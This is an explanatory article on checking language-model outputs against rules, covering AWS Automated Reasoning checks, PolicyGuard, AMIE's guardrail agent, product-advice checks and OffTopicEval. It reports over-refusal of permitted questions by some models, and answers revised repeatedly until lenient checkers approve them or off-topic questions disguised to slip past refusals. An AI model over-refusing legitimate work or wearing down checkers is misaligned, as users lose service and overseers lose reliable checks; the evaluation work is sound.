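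That standard seems too strict on tense but roughly right on causal claims. The present tense in "Among adults over 65, a daily walk is associated with fewer strokes" generalises from the sample, but the sentence still gives the age group and makes no causal claim. Writing that a daily walk "prevents strokes" gives readers a reason to act that isn't supported by the study.

Under Fu and colleagues' guidelines, human annotators similarly don't mark down a conclusion merely because nobody has tested it elsewhere, as long as the papers directly support it and its wording stays within what they measured. The team's own software, however, could label a conclusion "uncertain" because outside validation was missing. It matched the human label for only 3 of the 96 conclusions, while answering "moderate" every time would have matched 61.

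## Policy answers: testing a conclusion against written rules

Deciding whether a study justifies a causal claim often takes judgement, but deciding whether an employee can take parental leave may not, because a company's policy can state exactly who qualifies. If the policy grants leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months' service, a program can check whether a chatbot's answer follows from that rule.

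Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered all its customers this kind of consistency check since August 2025. The product, Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Bedrock, the company's service for building software that uses language models.

### From a policy document to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how the check works:

1. A language model reads the policy document and writes variables and logical rules. Each variable has a type, such as true/false or whole number, and a description in plain English. The company can then review and test the rules.
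2. For each answer, several language models separately translate the question and answer into *premises* (the facts of the case) and *claims* (the conclusions), using only those variables.
3. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests each claim against the rules and premises.

The leave policy needs three variables: `full_time` (true or false), `months` (a whole number) and `eligible` (true or false). The rule is

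(full_time and months ≥ 12) ⇒ eligible

where the arrow means "if … then". Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, you're eligible." The premises are full_time = true and months = 18, and the claim is eligible = true. The language models only translate, and the solver does the reasoning.

Let R be the rules, P the premises and C the claim. The verdict depends on two questions:

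| Can R, P and C all be true? | Can R, P and not-C all be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| No | No | Impossible |

In the example, not-C means that the employee isn't eligible. That can't be true if the rule and the premises are, so C follows from them and the claim is valid. If both C and not-C are possible, the answer depends on something the premises leave open.

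The last row holds because C is either true or false. If R and P could both hold, at least one of the two columns would contain a "yes", so two "no" answers mean that R and P contradict each other. This might happen if an employee claims to be both full-time and part-time. The software has to check for such conflicts first, because contradictory premises would otherwise make every claim pass the test for "valid".

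A solver can find exceptions that a language model misses. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), Amazon's paper on the product, gives the example of a pensioner with $35.40 who wants to visit a park. A chatbot answers that this isn't enough, since the ticket costs $35.75 after a 40% discount. Buying credits lowers the discount to 25%, but the credits are so cheap that the total falls to about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper combination. It returned "satisfiable", because the pensioner may or may not buy credits. "Invalid" would arguably be better, since the question was whether the visit was possible at all.

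### Three tests of the leave rule

The table shows what happens when the chatbot tells three full-time employees that they are eligible. The "one-way" column uses the rule above. The "two-way" column uses a stricter version, in which employees are eligible *if and only if* they meet both conditions.

| Length of service | Translation | One-way rule | Two-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | months = 11 | Satisfiable | Invalid |
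| Not stated | No value for months | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |
| "Nearly a year" | months = 12 (wrong) | Valid | Valid |

The solver can't rule out that someone with 11 months' service is eligible for another reason, because the one-way rule covers only people who meet both conditions and doesn't exclude anyone else. This result may be surprising because a person reading "full-time employees with at least 12 months' service get leave" would normally assume that nobody else does, and the solver doesn't.

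AWS's own documentation is unclear on this point. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the rule "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and classes a claim of eligibility after three months as invalid. That is correct only if the rule works in both directions. But AWS also recommends the if-then form for most rules, and its sample leave rule is one-way. (The sample also requires *more* than 12 months, so it wouldn't confirm leave for someone with exactly 12.)

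With a one-way rule, the check still doesn't confirm the wrong answer. But one option AWS suggests for a satisfiable result is to show the answer with a warning that it may be incomplete, so the employee with 11 months' service could still read that they qualify.

When the length of service is missing, "satisfiable" is the right verdict under either rule. The software also returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false, for example 14 months and 5 months of service. The chatbot can compare the two scenarios and ask the employee how long they have worked there.

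### When translations disagree

A language model should translate "nearly a year" as a number of months below 12. If it uses 12 instead, the solver correctly concludes that someone with 12 months' service is eligible, and the employee gets a wrong answer supported by a logical proof.

To catch such mistakes, the software compares translations from several models and calculates a confidence score, which is roughly the share of translations that agree in meaning. A claim below the chosen threshold gets the verdict "translation ambiguous". An and colleagues use three models and a default threshold of 3/3. If two models write 11 and one writes 12, neither version reaches the threshold, and the software shows both. If all three write 12, the confidence is 1.0 and the claim is valid.

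The protection is therefore weaker when models make the same mistakes. In Amazon's main test, the check accepted 27 wrong answers when it used a single translation and 10 when it required three matching translations. If each of the 27 had come from a random mistake by one model, almost none should have remained. Either the models often misread the same text in the same way, or the rules themselves were wrong, an error that comparing translations can't reveal.

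Requiring agreement also has a drawback, as it did in Zubeldia's reviewer of scientific papers. The check accepted 14.9% of right answers, down from 28.0%.

AWS recommends improving variable descriptions before lowering thresholds. Its example description for length of service specifies "complete months" and adds that 2 years should be converted to 24 months. Specifying complete months should help with "nearly a year", though a model that gives more weight to the conversion might still write 12.

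### Where "up to 99%" comes from

AWS announced the product's general release in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The post doesn't define "verification accuracy", describe the test data or give the share of answers that the check could confirm. In November 2025, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) released the first version of Amazon's paper, which reports more than 99% "soundness". The advertised figure is probably based on this measure or a similar one, but the announcement doesn't mention soundness.

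The later version by An and colleagues defines it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers accepted / all answers tested).

The researchers started with 377 correct answers to questions about 59 documents. They added 186 answers that should fail, most of which they made by removing a condition, reversing an answer or merging contradictory ones. The software checked every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions in total. It wrongly accepted an answer in 10 of them (0.6%), so the soundness was 99.4%.

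The denominator includes every answer that the check refused to confirm, so a program that rejected everything would score 100%. The published counts give a fuller picture:

| Checker | Right answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Miss rate | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon, two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
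| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

Of the 179 answers that Amazon's strictest version accepted, 10 were wrong. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%. If every verdict other than "valid" counts as a flag, the check had a recall of 98% and a precision of only 36%. (The paper gives a recall of 14.9% and a precision of 94.4%, because it calculates both for accepted answers.)

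An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness score by withholding approval. They chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable to measure, but "accuracy" in an advertisement suggests a different measure.

For every thousand answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the rates in the table imply that Amazon's check would accept roughly 143, including one wrong answer, and hold back about 808 right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept about 527, including four wrong ones. Amazon's check is better if a false approval would do a lot of damage. Otherwise, the plain language model might be more useful.

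The evidence behind these percentages also has weaknesses. Because the software checked each answer three times, the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four answers. The researchers generated most of the test errors mechanically, and they accept that real chatbots may make different ones. The figures come from Amazon's own team, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the test set isn't public.

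### Reviewing the rules and revising the answers

The main test used rules that nobody had reviewed, so a customer who reviews them carefully might get better results. An and colleagues tried this with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. After people spent several hours improving the rules, the check accepted 20 of 44 right answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from two. The improvement on right answers is encouraging. The result on wrong answers is weaker evidence, because accepting none of 18 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The researchers had also used some of the test questions while improving the rules.

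The "impossible" verdict is useful because it can expose conflicting rules, as it did in one of the problems they found. The policy states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, but a later section makes an exception for passengers the airline refused to let on board. The software had turned both passages into rules without connecting them. For those passengers, one rule required a refund and the other forbade it, so R and P conflicted and the software identified the two rules responsible.

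A chatbot can also use a verdict to rewrite its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. But the same check gave the feedback and judged the results, so the increase doesn't prove that the answers became more accurate.

The 14 questions in the main test set that the documents couldn't answer are a more informative test. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's check approved an answer to one of them. A group of three language-model judges approved nine of the answers revised with its own feedback, and three other checkers approved all 14. Repeated revision can evidently get an answer past a lenient checker without making it true.

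### Putting the rules in the prompt

Another approach is to give the rules to the model before it writes. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), in *VERAFI*, describe a financial assistant from AWS that does this. The assistant uses Claude Sonnet 4, which receives three passages from company filings and can use a calculator, run Python and search the web. Amazon's software turned accounting requirements into more than 80 formal rules, such as

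current ratio = current assets / current liabilities.

The assistant's prompt includes some of these rules and an instruction to check its calculations against them. No solver tests the finished answer, so the model can ignore a rule or apply it wrongly. According to the paper, the prompt contains both the formal and the plain-English version of each rule, but the published algorithm and prompt template insert only the plain English.

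| System | Factual correctness |
|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 52.4% |
| With tools and web search | 90.4% |
| With tools, web search and rules | 94.7% |

The scores come from another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tools and web search account for most of the improvement, and the rules account for 4.3 percentage points. The two prompts also differ in other ways. For instance, the one with rules asks for "a clear, concise financial analysis", which might have affected the score.

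Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't give the number of questions, but there were probably only 21, because the published rates for finding the right passages are all multiples of 1/21 (for example, 0.619 is 13/21 and 0.048 is 1/21). In a test of that size, a single question changes the score by 4.8 points, which is more than the entire gain from the rules.

The prompt also tells the model not to mention the rules in its answer, so the reader can't see which rules the model used. By contrast, the solver in Automated Reasoning checks returns the rules that support a valid claim.

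### Facts from a model, decisions from a solver

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a Fujitsu system that applies the rules after the text is written, checking confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating guidelines. The system reviews contracts rather than text from a language model, but a similar design could check generated answers.

PolicyGuard breaks each guideline into true/false questions about the contract. In one example, the company doesn't want the deadline for confirming an oral disclosure in writing to be longer than 10 days. GPT-4.1 reads the relevant clause and answers questions such as "Does this cover oral disclosures?" and "Is the deadline 10 days or less?" If the clause allows 30 days, the answers are yes and no. A solver, not the language model, then applies the rule to these answers, determines that the clause doesn't comply and flags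 it.

The researchers tested 95 guidelines on five contracts, which makes 475 decisions, and compared the results with those of the company's legal team. PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of cases, against 75.8% when GPT-4.1 received the guideline and contract and decided directly. But a program that approved everything would have been right 86.5% of the time, because only 64 of the decisions involved a breach. (The paper also describes the data as "roughly 70%" compliant, which doesn't fit its own baseline.) The precision and recall for each contract imply these approximate totals:

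| | GPT-4.1 alone | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches found (of 64) | 46 | 54 |
| False alarms | 90 | 20 |

PolicyGuard's main advantage was raising far fewer false alarms. It still missed about 10 breaches, though its miss rate was only around 2.6%, partly because breaches were rare.

Clearer rules explain part of the improvement. In a separate set of repeated tests, rewriting the guidelines more precisely and adding them to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% without a solver. The full system reached 93.4% and was more consistent, giving the same verdict in all ten runs for 97% of the decisions.

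PolicyGuard's advantage narrows against a stronger model. On a smaller set of guidelines and contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% by reading the original guidelines, while PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.1%. The advantage could be smaller still with the models of late 2026, but a company might want the solver anyway because its lawyers can inspect and edit each rule.

### Errors that the solver can't see

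A solver's proof is reliable only if the text was translated correctly into formal logic. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025), a position paper about mathematics, argues that no automatic system can verify such translations with high certainty.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) proposes translating the logic back into English, then into logic again, and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This should expose unstable translations. But if "nearly a year" becomes months = 12, a faithful translation back gives "12 months", which becomes months = 12 again, so the two versions match and the test misses the error.

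Rules can also be missing. Suppose the leave policy requires employees to submit a form, but the software omitted that requirement from the rules. An employee with two years' service who hasn't submitted the form would get the verdict "valid" instead of "satisfiable". AWS provides a report that scores how much of the source document the rules cover. The report could reveal this omission, but not a requirement that appears only in another document.

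Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *RVLLM* on how often this happens when people write the rules. They checked language models' solutions to school mathematics problems against three short sets of rules. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, got 23 problems wrong, and the check found 12 of these errors. It missed three because another model misread the solution, and eight because no rule applied to them. Writing more rules takes time. For a second test, on Singapore's railway regulations, a researcher spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations.

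A third kind of miss occurs when no variable represents something in the text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check may mark the claim as valid. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports that missing vocabulary of this kind was the main obstacle to translating driving law into logic.

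The software can list the parts it couldn't translate, but a developer has to look for them. AWS bases the overall verdict on the worst individual result, and its ranking from "ambiguous" to "valid" doesn't include "no translation". An answer could therefore apparently count as valid even if the software checked only half of it. A leave policy has no variables for investments, so a chatbot could correctly confirm someone's parental leave, recommend a savings account in the next sentence and still get a valid verdict. AWS says the checks don't detect off-topic content and directs developers to a separate filter.

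## Limits on advice: a medical interviewer and a shopping assistant

Many scope rules are harder to enforce than a simple ban on a topic, because the permitted and forbidden sentences are about the same subject. A filter that keeps savings tips out of a leave-policy chatbot only has to detect a change of subject. But if an assistant may ask a patient about stomach pain and may not say what is causing it, almost every message it writes is close to what the rule forbids.

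*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. This version interviews patients by text but leaves individual medical advice to a doctor.

AMIE first takes the patient's history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart. At the end, it summarises the patient's answers, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will review the conversation. The list of diagnoses goes into a clinical note for the doctor, along with a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. The doctor can edit all of this, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. So AMIE may diagnose, but the patient must not hear the diagnosis until a doctor has approved it.

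### How the system screens each message

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as either of two things:

- a diagnosis that interprets this patient's symptoms, history or test results
- a recommendation tailored to this patient, such as a treatment, a medicine, a lifestyle change, a test or a referral

The definition excludes general information, so on a literal reading "Ulcers can cause burning pain after meals" is allowed, but "your pain is probably from an ulcer" is not.

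AMIE's instructions include this rule, but the researchers didn't think that was enough. Worried patients push for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give them one. So a second program, the *guardrail agent*, screens every message before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the message, up to three times. The limit keeps the patient from waiting too long, but the published description doesn't specify what the patient receives if the third version still contains advice.

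Both programs run on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The guardrail agent's prompt contains the definition and a set of examples. To test the agent, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" individual advice. Agreement among the three was 80%. The researchers averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed with each other most, and the agent matched those labels 95.96% of the time.

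That figure is probably too high. The researchers had tuned the prompt on the same conversations they tested it on, leaving out only the 11 turns used as examples in it. Choosing the two students who agreed most also removes some of the disagreement that makes the task hard. The figure is plain accuracy, so it doesn't separate missed advice from false alarms.

Even a 4% error rate per turn adds up over a consultation. The labelled conversations had about 13 turns each, so if errors were independent, roughly four conversations in ten would contain at least one.

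### Compliance by AMIE and by clinicians

The researchers tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case had three consultations, one with AMIE, one with a primary care doctor, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule as AMIE. The actors knew they wouldn't get a diagnosis during the chat, but their scripts still required them to raise worries and ask questions, including questions about the diagnosis.

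Other doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a further group of doctors rated the results. The percentages for compliance correspond to these numbers of consultations:

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 54 (90.0%) | 55 (91.7%) | 43 (71.7%) |
| Definitely gave individual advice | 0 | 3 (5%) | 9 (15%) |

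AMIE comes second in the top row and first in the bottom one. In the six conversations where AMIE didn't clearly follow the rule, the rater was never certain that AMIE had broken it. Only one person rated each conversation, so a difference of one case between AMIE and the nurses and assistants means very little. A result of 0 out of 60 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The trial tested AMIE's instructions and the guardrail agent together, so it can't show how much the screening contributed. An automatic rater favoured AMIE more strongly than the human raters did. But that rater was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that wrote and screened AMIE's messages, so its ratings are hardly independent.

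The doctors' low score is weak evidence about doctors in general, because those tested had no training for this unusual format and medical schools often teach students to link history-taking to diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how clinicians would behave in practice.

### Advice phrased as information or as a question

Some of the clinicians' violations were obvious. When a pregnant patient taking epilepsy medicine asked about her dose, the doctor told her "i will order blood work" and said it was important to adjust the dose. No supervising doctor had approved this.

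Other cases are harder to classify. AMIE told one patient that it "would be helpful" to have a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. This sounds like part of the interview, but the patient would have to keep the log. In another conversation, a patient's laboratory report showed a "complete mole", a type of abnormal pregnancy, and the patient didn't know the term. The nurse practitioner explained it, mentioned a possible link with cancer and said that someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone levels. The explanation is general information, but the remark about monitoring is close to a recommendation. The rater didn't class either case as definite advice.

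The wording of a message is therefore a poor guide to what it does. Suppose a patient with a suspected ulcer mentions taking ibuprofen, a painkiller that can make ulcers worse. An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Message | Form | Individual advice? |
|---|---|---|
| "How often do you take it?" | Question | No |
| "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." | General information | Debatable |
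| "Have you thought about stopping it?" | Question | Yes |
| "Please stop taking it." | Instruction | Yes |

The second message would be harmless in a leaflet, but when sent to someone who has just reported stomach pain and ibuprofen use, it suggests both a cause and a remedy. A verifier can detect this only if it reads the conversation as well as the message.

The top grade on the students' labelling scale was for advice that named a diagnosis, a test or a treatment, and less specific advice counted as "probably" advice. If the raters in the trial applied a similar standard, a system could avoid every "definite" violation by keeping its advice vague.

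AMIE's interview can't avoid some hints about possible diagnoses, because the questions in its second stage are meant to distinguish one from another. A patient who hears "Has anyone in your family had stomach cancer?" may draw a conclusion that AMIE isn't permitted to state. A rule strict enough to prevent this would also exclude questions the interview needs.

### Urgent instructions

A scope rule can also block advice the patient needs immediately. In one published conversation, an actor plays a 47-year-old woman who probably has an ulcer. Near the end, she mentions that she vomited twice in the past week and seemed to see coffee grounds in it. This can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and people who notice it should normally get medical help straight away.

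AMIE replied that it could be "a sign of something significant", added it to her information and asked whether she had any other questions. In its next message, it told her that it couldn't recommend tests and that she would get instructions by email after a doctor reviewed the conversation.

"Go to an emergency department now" would be a recommendation tailored to her symptoms. The published definition has no exception for emergencies, so a guardrail agent that applied it literally would remove the sentence. The conversation doesn't show that this happened, since AMIE may never have drafted such a warning.

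The doctor's review doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system deliberately lets the doctor read the case later. The screen then offers only two choices, sending the message or requesting a follow-up. In interviews afterwards, doctors wanted more options, including a direct way to arrange emergency care.

The evaluators also found several plans, from AMIE and from both groups of clinicians, that should have moved the patient to more urgent care but didn't. The screening can't have caused AMIE's omissions, because it covers only the chat. But when the screening removes a warning from the chat, the patient depends on the plan, and on a doctor noticing what the plan leaves out.

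A narrow exception would probably be safer than asking the guardrail agent to judge what is urgent. Doctors could list the danger signs in advance and write a fixed message for each, such as "Vomit that looks like coffee grounds can mean bleeding. Call emergency services now." The software would send that message whenever the patient reported the sign, and the guardrail agent would let it through unchanged. Faster supervision is another option. Vedadi and colleagues mention Mo, a medical chatbot from the health company Alan. A doctor must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation.

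### Checking a car against the buyer's request

AMIE's limits come from its operator and are the same for every patient. A shopping assistant gets many of its limits from the buyer, who might want a car with six seats for less than $20,000. The assistant's job is to recommend cars, but only ones that meet these requirements.

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, checked seven language models' recommendations in response to requests for advice posted on Reddit in 2019. In 149 of the car requests, the buyer specified a type of transmission or which wheels the engine should drive. Each model answered each of these requests three times, giving 3,129 answers.

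The researchers compared the recommended cars with American and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications. They then read every answer that seemed to conflict with the request, and set aside those that openly admitted the mismatch or corrected it. The results for four of the models and the overall totals were:

| Model | Meets the requirement | Conflicts with it | Other or unknown |
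|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 0 | 367 |
| Claude Opus | 44 | 0 | 403 |
| Llama-70B | 62 | 6 | 379 |
| Mistral-14B | 18 | 17 | 412 |
| All seven models | 356 | 34 | 2,739 |

The check gave a clear result for only 12% of the answers. Car models often come in several versions with different transmissions, so a recommendation that doesn't name the exact version may be impossible to check. The 34 conflicts are a minimum, and finding none for GPT-5 and Claude Opus doesn't show that their other answers were right.

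Each model's conflict rate depends heavily on whether one counts the answers that the check could not settle. Mistral-14B's 17 conflicts are 3.8% of all its answers but almost half of the 35 that the check could settle. Neither figure is a good estimate of its true error rate, because the answers with enough detail to check may not be typical. In a similar test on headphones, the researchers could confirm the type of connection in 795 of 924 answers and found no conflicts.

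This check covers only the features named above, so a recommended car with the right transmission could pass even if it cost twice the buyer's budget.

### A 10% tolerance on a hard limit

Hallak and colleagues also built prototype checks that compare the text of an answer with the text of the request. The model has to write out its reasoning for these checks in labelled parts, including the buyer's facts and the firm requirements that follow from them. One check looks for a requirement whose value changes partway through.

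In the researchers' example, the buyer needs a car for at least six passengers that costs under $20,000. The answer first records both facts correctly, but its list of firm requirements then has a minimum of five passengers. The check takes the numbers from the request and from that list, and accepts a value if it is within 10% of the original:

|recorded − requested| / requested ≤ 0.10

For the passengers, this gives |5 − 6| / 6 = 16.7%, so the check flags the answer. The price matches, so the answer meets one of two requirements and scores 0.5. Changing the five to a six raises the score to 1.0 and removes the flag.

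The check works here because the numbers are small. Applied to other mistakes, the same rule gives some strange verdicts:

| Requirement in the answer | Difference | Verdict | Could it admit an unsuitable car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 passengers | 16.7% | Flag | Yes, a five-seater |
| At most $21,900 | 9.5% | Pass | Yes, one that is $1,900 over the limit |
| At most 6 passengers | 0% | Pass, if the check compares only the number | Yes, a two-seater |
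| At most $17,900 | 10.5% | Flag | No |

The check accepts a budget that is too high and rejects one that is too low, although every car under $17,900 is also under $20,000. The lower limit is still a mistake because it excludes cars the buyer could afford, but it can't lead to a car that costs more than the budget.

"At most six" is worse because it reverses the requirement while keeping the number. In a milder change of this kind, from the paper's example, the buyer wants a price *under* $20,000 but the answer records *at most* $20,000, which would allow a car at exactly that price.

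A percentage tolerance also allows larger errors as the number grows. If a school needs a bus with at least 20 seats, the check would accept one with 19, leaving a child without a seat.

Tolerances make sense for reported statistics, where a rounded figure still describes the recorded one. A buyer's limit does a different job, because it divides acceptable products from unacceptable ones. The check should therefore test whether every product that the answer's requirement allows is also one that the buyer would allow:

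- for a minimum, recorded ≥ requested
- for a maximum, recorded ≤ requested

The check must also confirm that no minimum has become a maximum, or the reverse. A solver could check this easily once a model has translated both sentences correctly. If the buyer writes "around $20,000", a tolerance is reasonable again, because the buyer has asked for one.

Hallak and colleagues describe the 10% rule as a prototype and say that compliance depends on the buyer's exact requirement. Even an exact version would check only what is written in the answer. An answer that correctly records six passengers but recommends a five-seater would pass this check. Only a comparison with the car's specifications would reveal the error.

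### What the word-based checks flagged

Two other checks in the prototype compare words. One flags an answer that leaves out facts from the request, and the other flags an answer that adds facts. The second check treats a recorded fact as added if fewer than half of its main words appear in the request or if it contains a number that the request doesn't.

Harmless paraphrases trigger these rules. If a buyer writes "I have a wife and four kids" and the answer records "family of 6", the check for added facts flags the correct detail as invented because "family" and "6" don't appear in the request. This check flagged 59% to 99% of answers, depending on the model.

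The researchers compared both checks with labels for 140 answers. The labels came from a single assistant, apparently an AI one, so they are a weak standard. Leaving out the unclear cases, the published counts give:

| Check | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a fact | 79% | 72% | 43% |
| Adds a fact | 24% | 92% | 9% |

About three out of four flags for added facts were false alarms. The check found nearly all the real additions, but it did so by flagging most of the answers.

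A third check, which flags answers that consider fewer than five products, was also faulty. In older results, it had flagged 100% of the answers about laptops and headphones because the software recognised only the names of vehicles and so did not count the laptops or headphones listed. Hallak and colleagues identified the cause and discarded these rates. A developer could catch such a fault by running the check on one answer that ought to pass.

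If the software can't find the list of facts in an answer, the two word-based checks raise no flag, so the answer looks the same as a good one.

### Keywords, topics and model judges

Keyword rules for scope, which block messages containing certain words or phrases, have the same weakness. A *topic classifier* sorts each message by subject and blocks the subjects the system shouldn't discuss. A *model judge*, like AMIE's guardrail agent, is a language model that is given the rule and checks whether a message breaks it.

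Suppose a medical interviewer has a keyword rule against "should" and a topic classifier that permits only medicine:

| Message | Keyword rule | Topic classifier | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should hear from a doctor soon." | Blocks | Passes | Pass |
| "I will order blood work." | Passes | Passes | Block |
| "A savings account would suit you." | Passes | Blocks | Block |

The topic classifier classifies the savings account message correctly, but it can't enforce AMIE's rule because a permitted question and a forbidden diagnosis are both about medicine. A model judge could in principle get all three messages right.

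It would also make mistakes that are harder to predict. In another part of their study, Hallak and colleagues asked models to choose between two cars for a buyer, then repeated the question with the cars in reverse order. The smallest model, Llama-8B, chose whichever car came first in 94 of 367 trials. A developer who uses a model as a judge should test whether irrelevant changes like this change its answer.

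The assistant can also decide for itself which questions fall outside its job and refuse them. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They gave each model instructions for 21 different roles, such as a bank's helper or a scheduler for medical appointments, with lists of what it could and couldn't discuss. The permitted questions suited each role, and the forbidden ones were factual exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers also had a language model disguise the exam questions as part of the assistant's job.

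The English results for six of the models were:

| Model | Accepts permitted questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

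Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates matter less than how much they vary. GPT-4o mini refused most forbidden questions, but also about a third of the permitted ones. If 50 of every 1,000 questions to a bank's assistant were off topic, GPT-4o mini would wrongly refuse about 335 permitted questions and GPT-5 about nine. GPT-5 would answer one of the 50 off-topic questions if they were all asked plainly, and about 18 if they were all disguised.

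Reminding a model of its instructions can help. When Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling the model to focus on its original instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of the disguised questions instead of 4.2%, and it still accepted 98.3% of the permitted ones. But with the same sentence, Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of permitted questions fell from 73.7% to 37.1%.

Refusals also became less reliable after a first mistake. Once Llama-3.3, acting as a personnel department's assistant, had answered a disguised question, it refused only 53.0% of plain off-topic questions, compared with 99.6% before. This supports using a separate verifier that doesn't treat the assistant's earlier answers as a precedent, though it may still need to read the conversation to understand the message.

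These tests are easier than AMIE's task in one important respect, because they leave out the borderline cases, which the medical students disagreed about. An exam question clearly has nothing to do with a bank, and the researchers kept a permitted question only if three people agreed that it belonged. They tested the assistants' own refusals, not separate topic classifiers, so the rates don't show how well a classifier would do.

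### Permission and truth

Whether advice is permitted and whether it is correct are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Within scope** | AMIE notes a patient's symptoms accurately for the doctor | AMIE leaves a symptom out of the note |
| **Outside scope** | AMIE tells a patient the right diagnosis | AMIE tells a patient the wrong diagnosis |

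AMIE's most likely diagnosis matched the intended one in 81.7% of the 60 cases, according to the automatic rater. Telling a patient that diagnosis would have broken the rule even when it was correct, because the rule exists so that a licensed doctor takes responsibility for the decision.

In the other 11 cases, AMIE gave the doctor a wrong leading diagnosis without breaking any rule. One of its notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and gave the absence of that pain as a reason why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A scope check would not flag this note, because AMIE is meant to write such notes. Comparing the note with the transcript could have revealed the missing symptom.

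A doctor's approval doesn't guarantee that someone will make that comparison. The supervising doctors agreed to send AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent raters judged that the doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in about 7% of cases and made it worse in about 22%. Some of this may reflect disagreement between doctors, and the supervisors had no special training for the task. Still, passing the advice to a doctor was a more reliable way to settle who was responsible for it than to correct its mistakes.

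## Clinical text: separate rules and one general verifier

When a patient leaves hospital, a language model can condense days of notes and test results into a discharge summary, but the draft may contain different kinds of error, such as a wrong laboratory value or an invented reason for a treatment. A developer can write a separate rule for each kind of error, or give one language model the patient's record and ask whether the record supports each claim. In 2025, researchers tried both approaches on MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital.

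### Six rules for discharge summaries

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) checks claims with separate rules. Its verifier doesn't use a model that generates text, so it gives the same verdict every time it checks the same input, and a doctor can see which rule a claim failed.

The software first breaks both the summary and the record into claims with four parts:

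p = (e, a, v, t)

The entity e is a drug, test or diagnosis, a is the attribute in question, v is its value and t is the time. "Metoprolol 50 mg daily on discharge", for example, gives the drug, its dosage, the value "50 mg daily" and the time "on discharge". A small language model turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software pairs each claim in the summary with the most similar claim in the record. Similarity only determines which two claims to compare. Six rules then determine whether the claim passes:

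| Rule | When it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The value or unit differs from the record | Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 1.2 in the summary and 2.1 in the record |
| Presence | The summary omits an important event | The record has three days of intravenous antibiotics, and the summary has none |
| Timing | Events come in a different order | The fever ends before discharge in the summary, but lasts until discharge in the record |
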